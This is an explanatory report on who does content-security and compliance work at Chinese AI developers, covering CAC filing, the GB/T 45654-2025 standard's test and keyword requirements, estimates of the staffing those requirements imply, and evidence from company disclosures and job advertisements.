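# Who does safety work at Chinese AI developers: compliance teams, annotators and content-security vendors

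## Why Chinese AI developers employ content-security staff

In mainland China, a company that offers a chatbot, an image generator or a similar service to the public is legally responsible for what the service produces. Before launch, it must show regulators that its model seldom produces prohibited content, and after launch it must keep finding and removing such content. Chinese companies call this work content security (内容安全). The prohibited material ranges from obscenity and false information to incitement against the socialist system, and regulators watch political content most closely. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also polices the rest of the Chinese internet.

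### The two meanings of anquan

Most of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the national standard that developers follow when they prepare a model for approval, deals with controlling content. Its two English titles don't make this clear. They differ because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The Chinese drafters used "security", while translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety" because they took the text to be mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems rather than sabotage or deliberate abuse.

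If a user asks a chatbot what happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 and it describes soldiers firing on protesters, that is a content-security failure in China, even if the answer is accurate. Frontier risk, by contrast, is the risk of catastrophic harm from very capable AI. A model that gives a novice working help with a biological weapon is a frontier-risk failure regardless of local speech laws.

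Content security also covers non-political risks. CSET found that the standard's predecessor, from February 2024, listed algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement alongside guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history. The document mentioned frontier risks only briefly. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes in the explainer *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that it told developers to pay attention to models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make chemical and biological weapons, but gave no further detail. The drafters of the national standard then dropped the passage.

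Because the word anquan covers all of this, an anquan department may have nothing to do with frontier risk. Official texts can be just as ambiguous. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), a news summary of a draft revision of China's main internet-services regulation, lists a stronger response to "larger" AI anquan risks among the changes. The phrase could refer to a flood of fake news or to a model that escapes human control.

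### The legal duty

The duty to control content comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English in the AGORA archive. The CAC and six other central agencies issued them on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API, which lets other companies' software call the model. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a laboratory can do without the staff this report describes until it offers its model to the public in mainland China.

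Several articles impose duties that require staff. Article 8 requires providers to give the annotators who label training data clear rules and training, and to spot-check their labels. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Article 15 requires a complaints channel with published time limits for replies. Article 19 requires providers to explain, when inspectors ask, where their training data came from and how annotators labelled it. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, with criminal liability where a violation amounts to a crime.

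Article 17 is the most important provision before launch. It requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security had already used that phrase for online platforms in the *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services* (2018). Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, reports that in practice the phrase covers all the typical chatbots and image generators. Industry insiders suggested that officials sometimes extend it to products meant only for business customers.

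### Filing and registration

As written, Article 17 only extends an existing procedure. Since March 2022, companies with recommendation algorithms had been reporting them to the CAC within ten working days after launch, and that algorithm filing remains largely a formality. In practice, the CAC set up a second, much more demanding procedure for public generative AI, in which officials test the model before launch. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that practice came first and formal law-making might follow. Chinese companies mean this second procedure when they speak of filing a large model (大模型备案), and many services have to complete both.

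Whether a product needs a full filing depends on who controls the model, according to Sabio (2026) in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a consultancy that sells filing help to foreign firms. A company needs a full filing if it trained its own model, changed the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of someone else's, or runs an open-source model itself. An app that passes its users' requests to an already filed model without changing it usually needs only registration with the local CAC office.

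Registration is lighter because officials have already reviewed the underlying model and its training data. The applicant must still block prohibited inputs, review outputs, and supply test questions with results. Products that completed registration in May and June 2026 include a customer-service assistant for the ride-hailing company Didi, a model from the appliance maker Gree, and an app from a provincial hospital of traditional medicine (Sabio, 2026, *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*). A hospital is unlikely to employ anyone to maintain lists of banned political phrases, which is one reason a market for vendors exists.

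For a full filing, the developer generally starts by assessing its own model against the national standard, using thousands of test questions. It writes up the results in a self-assessment report and attaches its user service agreement, annotation rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It submits the package to the CAC office of the province where the company is based, along with test accounts that let officials use the model before the public can. If they are not satisfied, the developer retrains or adjusts the model and they test it again. The filing then goes through national-level review. A successful applicant receives a filing number, which it must display in the product.

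The officials' own tests are the least visible part of the process. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the tests centre on content security, but they disagreed on whether provincial offices test models or only forward the papers to Beijing. Some said the CAC had outsourced the testing to agencies they did not name. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which summarises *Financial Times* reporting, adds that many questions concern politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping, and that the review also covers training data and safety processes. These accounts date from 2024, but the process seems broadly unchanged, since Sabio's guide of August 2026 still describes test accounts, repeated rounds of correction and requirements that vary by province.

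Scholars have disagreed about whether the filing procedure is a form of licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many firms merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which made the procedure work like licensing. The interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for full filings, because officials see the model before launch and can keep it offline. The rejection rate is unknown because rejected developers can fix their models and try again, and the government publishes only the successes. The typical wait is also unknown. Beijing officials, who have a reason to advertise speed, announced in February 2026 that they had cut the average to two months, as GMT8 Press reported in *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Sabio, a consultancy with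 a reason to stress difficulty, warns that filing can take several months if a model needs repeated testing.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November. Ten months earlier the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings rose by two thirds over that period, while registrations more than doubled. In September and October, local offices registered 224 applications, compared with 133 new filings. A growing share of the additions are products built on another developer's model. The totals count services rather than companies, and one company can hold several.

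Content-security work continues after a company receives its filing number. In a nationwide campaign against AI misuse in 2026, the CAC counted failure to file among the offences and pressed companies that had already filed to do more. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu tightened their review of training data and outputs for their chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot. This is the regulator's own account, and it gives no figures for how much tighter the review became.

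### Where the staff and the tools came from

Little of this was new to the larger companies. Chinese law had long made internet platforms liable for what their users posted, even when the platform did not know in advance that a post was illegal. Batke and Edelson, in *Service-Level Censorship*, trace the resulting workforce back to the 1990s, when the founder of one internet company cut off political discussions herself. By 2019 ByteDance reportedly had more than three thousand censors in a single city. Between 2015 and 2022 Chinese employers posted over 1.7 million job advertisements for such work, and more than 3,000 firms existed only to supply workers for it to other companies. Software handled the obvious cases and left the rest to people. A worker at a search engine said that a front-line reviewer handled over 10,000 items a day. The government sent orders about particular cases but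 no complete list of banned words, so each company compiled its own and had reason to err on the side of caution.

Companies that already ran platforms could use these departments, word lists and classifiers for chatbots. A start-up that had never run a platform had to build the same capacity or buy it. The government treats reviewers as a permanent part of the industry. Article 12 of the draft regulation of July 2026, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), would require internet companies to strengthen the management and training of their staff, particularly information-security reviewers.

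A social network is responsible for carrying posts that its users write. Article 9 of the Interim Measures treats the provider of a generative AI service as the *producer* of the content, so the company is responsible for text that no person wrote and nobody could read beforehand. Deleting that text does not help much, because the model can produce the same thing in other words for the next user. For this reason, the rules also cover how the model is trained.

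### Four places to control content

A developer can act on the training data, on the trained model, on what the user types and on what the model replies.

Developers control training data by removing prohibited material before the model learns from it. The Standardization Administration of China requires them to filter all of their data using keywords, classification models (separate models that sort text or images into risk categories) or manual spot checks, and to reject sources with too much prohibited material. Industry analysts call the idea "safe in, safe out". Filtering reduces the amount of data available, and developers already struggle to find enough good data. In April 2024, Alibaba argued for looser controls on training data and more restrictions on outputs. Compliance is also hard to verify. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies can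 train on non-compliant data and hide it.

The trained model can still produce unwanted output, so developers train it further on sensitive questions paired with acceptable answers or refusals. Yu calls this value alignment training in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. Developers elsewhere use the same technique to make models refuse dangerous requests, but in China the training includes "core socialist values". The developer then runs its test questions, reviews the failures and trains the model again. The results of this training are stored in the model's weights, so they remain when someone downloads it.

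The company runs filters on inputs and outputs in its own service, outside the model. One filter checks the user's message and can block it or end the conversation, and the company may suspend a user who keeps trying. Another checks the reply but sometimes acts late, so a DeepSeek user sees an answer appear and then vanish seconds later, as Batke and Edelson describe. The same model on a foreign server runs without these filters and answers more freely, though often still with a slant from its training. Filters are crude, but a company can add a phrase to its keyword library the day a scandal breaks, without retraining the model. Some phrases are sensitive only in combination; one reviewer explained that "concentration camp" became sensitive only next to "Xinjiang".

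Three groups do content-security work for Chinese AI developers. A developer's own compliance team writes the self-assessment, deals with the CAC's testers, keeps the keyword library and question banks current, and monitors the live service. Annotators, some employed and some outsourced, label data and write or grade the example answers used to train the model. Content-security vendors such as NetEase Yidun sell ready-made input and output filters, test questions, and help with the regulatory filing. The groups overlap. Alibaba, for example, must get its Qwen models through the CAC's tests, and its cloud division sells content-security tools to other developers who face the same tests.

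## The national standard that sets the workload

How much work these three groups have depends largely on the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, whose official title begins *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025). The standard came out in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. Its main text sets out what a provider must do with its training data, model and live service. Appendix A lists 31 risks. Appendix B explains how an assessor should check a developer's work, and it contains most of the sample sizes and pass marks that can be used to estimate staffing.

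### The 31 risks

Appendix A sorts the risks into five groups. The first, violations of the core socialist values, has eight entries. Three are narrowly political: inciting people to subvert state power, harming the nation's security, interests or image, and inciting separatism or undermining social stability. The other five are terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else that the law prohibits. The second group covers nine kinds of discrimination, from ethnicity and belief to occupation and health. The third has five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets, and the fourth has seven violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy or reputation. The fifth applies to services with high safety needs, such as medical or financial advice, and has two entries, one for answers that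 are badly wrong and one for answers that contain no gross error but don't help the user.

The standard's first two groups come almost phrase by phrase from Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's binding Interim Measures. The standard turns the article's list into categories for which a developer can count keywords and test questions.

The developer must write test questions about each of the 31 risks and set criteria for recognising each one in an answer. Its classification models must be able to detect all 31. Checks on a source of training data cover 29, leaving out the two about specialised services. The keyword library and the questions that a model must refuse need to cover only the 17 risks in the first two groups.

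| Risk group | Risks | Keywords per risk | Output-test questions per risk | Must-refuse questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | none | 20 | none |
| Rights of others | 7 | none | 20 | none |
| Specialised services | 2 | none | 20 | none |
| Sum of the minimums | 31 | 2,500 | 1,130 | 340 |
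| Required total | | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

The category minimums account for 2,500 of the 10,000 required keywords (8 × 200 + 9 × 100) and 1,130 of the 2,000 required output-test questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20). The developer decides how to distribute the other 7,500 keywords and 870 questions.

Bit Wise, which analysed a 2024 draft with the same figures, saw the narrower coverage of the keyword library and the must-refuse questions as evidence that political censorship was the drafters' priority. The keyword library's narrower coverage also has a technical reason, because a word list can catch a banned slogan but can't detect that a paragraph infringes a copyright or gives away a trade secret. The test questions are better evidence, since a developer could easily write fifty about privacy and the drafters required only twenty. Even there, the drafters required as many questions about discrimination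 by age or occupation as about incitement to subvert the state. Only the keyword library must have more entries per risk for the first group than for the second.

### Writing the test

Staff must update the keyword library at least once a week and the question banks at least once a month. The standard sets no minimum size for an update, so adding one word would technically be enough. Bit Wise attributes the monthly schedule to the need to keep up with changing censorship directives, so someone at the company has to track them.

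Besides the 2,000 output-test questions, a developer needs two refusal banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse. The other contains questions it should answer even though they touch on delicate subjects: China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. This second bank must include at least 20 questions on each of these 13 subjects, or at least 260 in total.

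Because of the second bank, a chatbot that declined to discuss Chinese history at all would fail, so the developer has to work out what an acceptable answer looks like and train the model to give it. The standard provides little guidance on this because it contains no sample questions or answers. The developer writes the questions, grading procedure and grading criteria, and then grades its own model.

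Companies write their own test questions, so they can make the test too easy. Bit Wise pointed out that the draft required only simple questions and answers, with no attempt to trick the model into misbehaving. In the final version, the drafters go slightly further and suggest that developers build another bank of questions that can push their particular model into risky answers, and use it for training and retesting. They offer this only as an example of a suitable measure, so the officials' own tests during filing remain the main protection against an easy test.

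### How long the hand-checking takes

Software does much of the assessment. It must check at least a tenth of the training data, using keywords, classification models or similar tools, and 98% of the data it checks must pass. It also grades at least 1,000 of the model's answers. People must also read samples, and the table below estimates how long that reading would take for one text-only model. The sample sizes and pass marks come from the State Administration for Market Regulation, while the minutes per item are illustrative assumptions.

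| What people check | Sample | Pass mark | Assumed time per item | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable | 1 minute | 67 |
| Answers to output-test questions | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable | 2 minutes | 33 |
| Answers to must-refuse questions | 300 | at least 95% refused | 30 seconds | 2.5 |
| Answers to must-answer questions | 300 | at most 5% refused | 30 seconds | 2.5 |
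| Total | 5,600 | | | 105 |

On these assumptions, one person could finish the reading in less than three weeks. The estimate depends mostly on how long each training-data item takes to read. The standard doesn't define the length of an item, which might be a short comment or a long article. At five minutes each, the 4,000 items would take 333 hours and the total would rise to about 370. The estimate also assumes that one person reads each item once and that the model passes on the first attempt.

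The sample is 4,000 items for each data type, however large the dataset is, so a very large text model needs no more hand-checking than a small one. A developer that trains on text, images, audio and video must check 16,000 items in all, and a video takes longer to check than a paragraph.

Preparing the material probably takes longer than checking it. If writing a question with its grading notes takes five minutes and choosing a keyword takes one, 3,000 questions and 10,000 keywords would take about 417 hours. But few companies would start from nothing, since they can reuse or buy a word list.

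A handful of people could therefore meet the written minimums, so the standard alone cannot explain a large content-security department. Failed tests add work, as do provincial officials who want better results than the standard requires. This is why the vendor NetEase advises its customers to exceed the minimums.

The standard allows a listed risk in up to 160 of the 4,000 training items and 100 of the 1,000 answers. In each refusal test, the model may get up to 15 of the 300 questions wrong. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was exactly 90% would fail the answer test about half the time by chance, so a cautious developer aims higher than 90%.

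The 90% mark is also harder to reach than it looks because it applies to the model's raw answers, before any filtering. A company can't pass by putting a bought filter in front of a model that has had no training on sensitive questions. Officials can check this. The Guangzhou city government's guide for applicants lists two kinds of test account among the filing materials, one with the company's review filters switched on and one without them.

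### Staff for the live service

Several other provisions create work for particular people. The developer must put someone in charge of intellectual property in the training data, and Appendix B has the assessor interview that person to see whether they understand the subject. Engineers must audit the code and open-source frameworks for vulnerabilities and check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave. The standard also sets detailed rules for the annotators who label training data.

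After launch, the provider needs enough monitoring staff (监看人员) for the scale of the service. Their duties include following changes in national policy and analysing complaints, and the provider must use what they find to improve the model's answers. An assessor reads the records of these improvements and interviews the staff. The standard gives no ratio of staff to users, so a company has to justify the number it chooses.

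The rule on monitoring after launch is the only staffing rule in the standard that depends on the size of the service. A start-up with ten thousand users and a company with a hundred million must read the same number of training items, but the larger company needs more people to monitor its service. Bit Wise thought the big technology companies probably have whole teams for content control on models already in use.

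Providers must also repeat the assessment after every important update to the model, but the standard doesn't define "important". A company that counted four releases a year as important would have 420 hours of reading instead of 105. A company whose model runs on the user's phone or computer must also build a filter into the device, keep logs of what the filter does, and send out new keywords whenever the device is online.

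### From TC260-003 to the final version

Most of these figures predate the standard. They first appeared in TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) of the Standardization Administration of China released in February 2024. Work on the national standard began in June 2023, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety* (Geopolitechs, 2024), a newsletter article that describes such technical documents as stopgaps until a standard is ready. The committee opened a draft, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024), for public comment in May 2024, and the final version followed eleven months later.

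The sentence on frontier risk in TC260-003 covered deception, self-replication, self-modification, malware and weapons. The committee attached no test to it and placed it in Chapter 4, among the general provisions, while the self-assessment covered only Chapters 5 to 8. The list of 31 risks did not mention weapons, deception or self-replication. A developer could therefore report that it met every requirement without assigning anyone to consider frontier risks.

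The May 2024 draft replaced the general provisions with an overview that named cybersecurity, data security and personal information as the key issues, and it dropped the sentence on frontier risk. The final version doesn't restore that sentence in the main text or the appendices. The closest entries are broad, such as endangering national security, promoting terrorism or endangering someone's physical health. An assessor could use one of these to fail an answer that explained how to make a nerve agent, but no provision requires a developer to write a test question about nerve agents. No provision deals with a model that deceives its developers or copies itself to another computer.

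Neither version gives a reason for the deletion. The sentence had created no measurable work, so removing it probably eliminated no jobs, but the document that developers use to assess themselves no longer explicitly mentions frontier risk.

The drafters relaxed some other rules. TC260-003 had required anyone building a service on another company's model to use one that had completed filing. The draft dropped this clause after criticism from industry, and Geopolitechs concluded that companies could now adapt foreign open models such as Llama 3. TC260-003 had also required providers to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. Providers now set and publish their own limits. The draft kept a requirement to assess the chip supply chain, but the final version removed it.

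The final version made the assessment more detailed. In the draft, the 90% mark for the model's answers appeared only in Appendix B, which is labelled "for reference", but the final version makes it a requirement in the main text. Test questions must now cover every language that the service supports. The assessment now requires a sample of 4,000 items from each type of training data, instead of 4,000 from the training data as a whole. For nearly every provision, Appendix B now describes what the assessor should examine and find, and how to decide whether the developer complies. For example, an assessor checking how the developer chose its data sources samples at least 10% of the developer's records and looks at what it did with sources in which more than 5% of the content was prohibited.

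Much of the added work is record-keeping, since a company that filters its data carefully but keeps no records would fail. However, the final version drops TC260-003's requirement for three signatures on an in-house assessment report, from the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the whole assessment and the person responsible for its legal part.

### The companies that helped to write it

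The final version names 41 organisations as drafters. The first two are state bodies, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security is listed further down. Universities are well represented, and the companies that must pass the test are too, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, iFlytek, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI.

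Some of the national standard's drafters, including Alibaba Cloud and Hangzhou NetEase Intelligent Enterprise Technology, also make money from other companies' compliance. The NetEase company belongs to the same group as the vendor NetEase Yidun. Neither it nor DeepSeek was among the drafters of the earlier document, TC260-003. Zhipu, Baichuan and SenseTime helped draft TC260-003 but are not listed as drafters of the national standard, and ByteDance and Tencent are not listed for either. Lenovo and Oppo, which make computers and phones, joined the drafters for the national standard, and its final version added a section on models that run on users' devices.

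The lists don't show who proposed what, or whether a company wrote whole chapters or only attended meetings. Still, companies that took part saw the requirements early and could object to those they found impractical. A start-up that didn't take part may end up buying advice from a company that did.

### Whether a recommended standard binds

China's regulators chose to make the content-security standard a recommended one, marked GB/T, which companies may in principle ignore. Mandatory standards are marked GB alone, and regulators do issue them for AI. Covington's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard that sets out how providers must label AI-generated content and took effect in September 2025.

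A company that needs to file has little choice in practice. SESEC's *China's Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*, a European account of a TC260 briefing for companies in April 2024, reports that applicants must assess themselves against these requirements. The Guangzhou city government exempts products that need only registration from the assessment report, so the full workload falls mainly on companies that need a full filing.

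Other recommended standards have acquired similar force. According to IAPP's *China proposes significant amendments to the national standard on personal information protection* (2026), companies and regulators widely use GB/T 35273, a non-binding privacy standard, as a benchmark for compliance with the privacy law. GB/T 45654 is already gaining influence through other documents. T/CSAC 023-2025, an industry association's guidelines on generative AI for minors, lists it among the texts that readers must apply together with the guidelines.

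Some provisions may bind less than others. In a foreword to its translation, CSET questioned how far anyone could enforce the stricter measures while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing training data and protecting intellectual property were hard to enforce. TC260-003 also let a developer report that it failed a provision, as long as it explained why and described either an equally effective measure or a plan to comply.

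Enforcement is easiest where officials can repeat the test. With an account on the unreleased model, they can type in questions and count the refusals in an afternoon. It would be much harder for them to check whether anyone at the company read 4,000 items of training data, so a developer that is short of staff would save the most work, at the least risk of being caught, by skimping on that review.

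## In-house compliance teams

In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that an AI company in Hangzhou had failed the CAC's test of its model without knowing why. According to the trade magazine Marketing-Interactive's account, an employee said the model passed on the second attempt, after months of "guessing and adjusting". The employee spoke anonymously, and the company is identified only by its city. Hangzhou is home to Alibaba, DeepSeek and many smaller developers, so the company could have had thousands of content reviewers or almost none.

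ByteDance, Alibaba, 01.AI and Moonshot, the start-up behind the chatbot Kimi, were among the developers under review at the time. According to Firstpost's *Socialist AI* (2024), which summarised the newspaper's report, developers had to host the CAC officials examining their models. Those that failed adjusted their models using feedback and advice from other companies in the industry. Another summary, by NBC Chicago, describes the testers as local CAC officials. This supports the claim by some of Bit Wise's interviewees that provincial offices test models themselves instead of just forwarding the papers to Beijing.

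The Hangzhou case suggests that much of a compliance team's work is diagnosing failures rather than doing paperwork. If officials don't explain why a model failed, staff have to work out which answers caused it, perhaps ones that were too frank about a former leader. The most useful person to ask is probably someone at a company that has already passed. Engineers then have to retrain the model, because officials can test it with the company's filters switched off.

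Developers also used classification models to replace risky answers with safer text, Firstpost reported. Some blocked whole topics concerning China's political leaders. A blanket ban saves staff time because nobody has to decide what an acceptable answer is. But the standard includes questions that models must answer, which limits how far developers can rely on bans.

Firstpost also reported signs that officials paid less attention to a model once it was live. Fang Binxing, known for developing the "great firewall" that blocks foreign websites, wanted real-time monitoring in addition to the filing. Officials have since moved closer to his position, at least in public, with the CAC's 2026 campaign against AI misuse.

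*Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, an opinion column in the South China Morning Post, draws on conversations with employees at Chinese technology companies who found the rules easy to live with and thought the government was much more lenient towards AI than towards social media. The columnist's main written evidence is the softening of the Interim Measures between the April 2023 draft and the final version in July, so the conversations probably took place before most developers had been through the tests. People at companies that run social media are also more likely to make that comparison, and a start-up that has never moderated a platform might judge the same rules differently.

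### Clearer rules by the end of 2025

Developers now know much more about what they have to pass. The *Wall Street Journal* article *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) reported that Beijing had formalised its rules in November after working on them with AI companies. These rules are almost certainly the national standard, which took effect that month and several developers helped to draft.

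Keegan's *Chinese AI chatbots reportedly must answer 2,000 questions, prove censorship compliance* describes a test of 2,000 frequently updated questions and a 95% refusal rate on forbidden topics. These figures have circulated in a slightly misleading form, because the 95% applies only to the standard's separate bank of must-refuse questions.

With published pass marks, a company like the one in Hangzhou could rehearse before the officials arrived. It still wouldn't know which questions they would ask or how strictly they would grade the answers, so people who have seen the tests before are valuable. Woo reported in *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test* that specialised agencies now help developers pass. Developers are presumably paying in part for an agency's knowledge of other companies' failures, which in 2024 a developer had to collect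 through its own contacts.

The authorities also removed nearly a million pieces of published AI-generated material in three months, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), which adds that some officials were wary of regulating too much in case China fell behind. Semafor and Keegan both relied on the *Journal*, so their accounts don't independently confirm its reporting. The removals may include material that people made with AI and posted on ordinary platforms, so the total doesn't measure how often chatbots failed.

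### What MiniMax and Zhipu told investors

Press accounts of the tests contain almost no information about the size of the teams that prepare for them. Listing documents are another possible source, because a company that sells shares in Hong Kong has to describe its staff, risks and internal controls. Two of the start-ups, MiniMax and Zhipu, listed there in January 2026.

MiniMax makes the video generator Hailuo and a companion app, called Xingye in China and Talkie abroad, in which users chat with virtual characters. Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that the company had 385 employees in September 2025, nearly 74% of them in research and development. That leaves about 100 people for all other work, including sales, marketing, finance, law, personnel and any compliance staff outside the research departments. Engineers who train the models on sensitive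 questions may count as researchers, and workers from an outside supplier would probably not be included in the total.

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains who handles risk at the company. Business teams identify risks in their daily work, try to prevent them and report anything unusual. The legal team designs and coordinates the risk management system, gathers information from departments through interviews and questionnaires, and supervises how they carry it out. Internal auditors then evaluate the system independently. Staff must report serious problems to management immediately.

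Under this arrangement, the people who run Xingye would normally be the first to deal with a character that said something prohibited, and the lawyers would set the procedure. MiniMax also mentions a compliance department, which works with the legal, finance and operations departments on internal controls and helps handle whistleblowers' reports. But its risk system has no separate tier for compliance or content security. The scheme is common among listed companies and covers bribery and accounting errors as well as chatbots, so it shows who is accountable for a failure but not how many people read conversations.

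MiniMax also listed 24 issues it considers important to its long-term business, including product responsibility, responsible marketing, and information security and privacy protection. Neither content security nor frontier risk is listed separately, though either could come under product responsibility. The board's audit committee oversees risk management, and its three other committees cover remuneration, nominations and corporate governance. The company reported that risk-management failures led to no material compliance penalties in 2025.

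In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax counted an average of 27.6 million monthly users across its products, or about 72,000 per employee. Some 20 million of them used Talkie or Xingye. If one user in a thousand did something each month that a person had to check, there would be 27,600 checks a month. At two minutes each, they would take 920 hours, or about six people working full time. At ten minutes each, which is plausible for a long conversation with a virtual character, they would require 29 people, more than a quarter of the staff outside research.

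The one-in-a-thousand proportion is only an illustration, and a company can lower it by letting software decide more cases. Some users are also abroad, and the Interim Measures don't cover their conversations. MiniMax reports Talkie and Xingye together, so its figures don't show how many users are in mainland China, but 73% of its 2025 revenue came from outside mainland China. Its staff therefore have to meet both Chinese content rules and the laws of many other countries.

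In its prospectus, MiniMax (2025) briefly described the safeguards in its agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for users. The agent refuses requests that involve illegal activity, fraud or harm, explains the refusal and stops the task. The company did not say in this description who writes the rules or reviews the failures. It planned to spend about 70% of the money it raised on developing models, 20% on products and 10% on working capital and general purposes. This summary has no separate item for content-security staff, but the company could pay them from any of the three categories.

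Zhipu, which also uses the name Z.ai, was more direct about the regulatory risk. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reported that the rules oblige Zhipu to screen out information the government considers illegal, and that the company warned investors it could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant. The warning confirms that Zhipu treats content control as a legal duty that could cost it money, but it doesn't show that the company expected trouble, because companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in disclosures to investors.

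Zhipu is roughly twice the size of MiniMax. Its workforce fell from nearly 1,000 to about 800 by the middle of 2025, according to an AI-generated timeline in Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to 640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The timeline doesn't show which departments lost people. Zhipu plans to hire alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as their developers intend, but they wouldn't necessarily join the team that handles filings. The company, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, earmarked HK$417 million, about a tenth of the money from its listing, for working capital and other general purposes. As at MiniMax, that money could cover legal and administrative salaries.

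### What job advertisements reveal

Job advertisements have to tell applicants what the work is, so they can be more specific than a prospectus, where a company's lawyers choose the level of detail. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, uses a snapshot of vacancies from 23 June 2026 to infer the strategies of DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. Its published table records whether each company was hiring in eight areas: coding, role-play, robotics, science, cars, image and video generation, voice, and hardware. The table has no row for safety, content security or compliance.

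The eight areas in the table are all products or fields of research, so the table doesn't show whether the six companies were hiring for such work. Any vacancies for content reviewers that day, for example, wouldn't appear in it. The table also records only whether vacancies existed, so it can't be used to compare the number of people working in each area.

The study covers both standalone companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu) and research teams within much larger groups (ByteDance's Seed and Alibaba's Qwen). Wu and colleagues left Seed and Qwen out of their comparison of sales and marketing jobs because the parent companies may handle those functions. Content-security jobs call for the same caution, since a vacancy for someone to review ByteDance's chatbot may appear under a moderation department that the study didn't count as part of the AI business.

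Job advertisements in general are also an imperfect guide to team size. They describe the people a company wants to hire rather than those it already employs, so a stable team of fifty may advertise less than a new team of three. One advertisement can lead to several hires or none. Some workers transfer from another department without answering an advertisement, and others answer one placed by a labour supplier. The listed duties are still fairly good evidence of what a job involves, because a false description would attract unsuitable applicants and waste the company's time.

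A count of job vacancies with *anquan* (安全, "safety" or "security") in the title would mix people who protect servers with people who review models' answers on political topics, because the usual word for cybersecurity, *wangluo anquan* (网络安全), also contains *anquan*.

### DeepSeek's expansion

DeepSeek's job advertisements show how misleading such a count could be. In June 2026 the company announced that it would at least double the size of every department, and it listed vacancies in more than 30 categories. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, analysed them in The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). One advertisement, for engineers who prepare data for a coding agent, includes a "Cybersecurity Special Project". Applicants need to think like an attacker, find software vulnerabilities, write code that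 exploits them and train agents to find such vulnerabilities.

These engineers would also design tests of the model's performance. A team concerned with frontier risk might run similar tests to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, but ASPI describes this project's aim as making the agent better at finding vulnerabilities, and the advertisement gives no further detail about its purpose. Treating the word "cybersecurity" as a sign of safety work would therefore mean counting people whose job is to increase an ability that worries safety researchers.

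Other vacancies at DeepSeek were closer to compliance, in its legal, administrative, personnel and finance departments. A new lawyer might prepare CAC filings, but might equally handle foreign privacy law or contracts for a company that had just raised US$7.4 billion. The Strategist's analysis mentions no vacancy specifically for content review, keyword libraries or filing.

DeepSeek wanted search engineers who could deal with different languages, regions and "content ecosystems", a job that may involve content control less directly. The Strategist takes this requirement to mean that answers would vary with the politics and laws of the user's country, including bans on politically unwelcome information. That is possible, since a search tool in mainland China has to leave out prohibited pages, but the phrase could also just refer to the different websites that Chinese and foreign users rely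 on.

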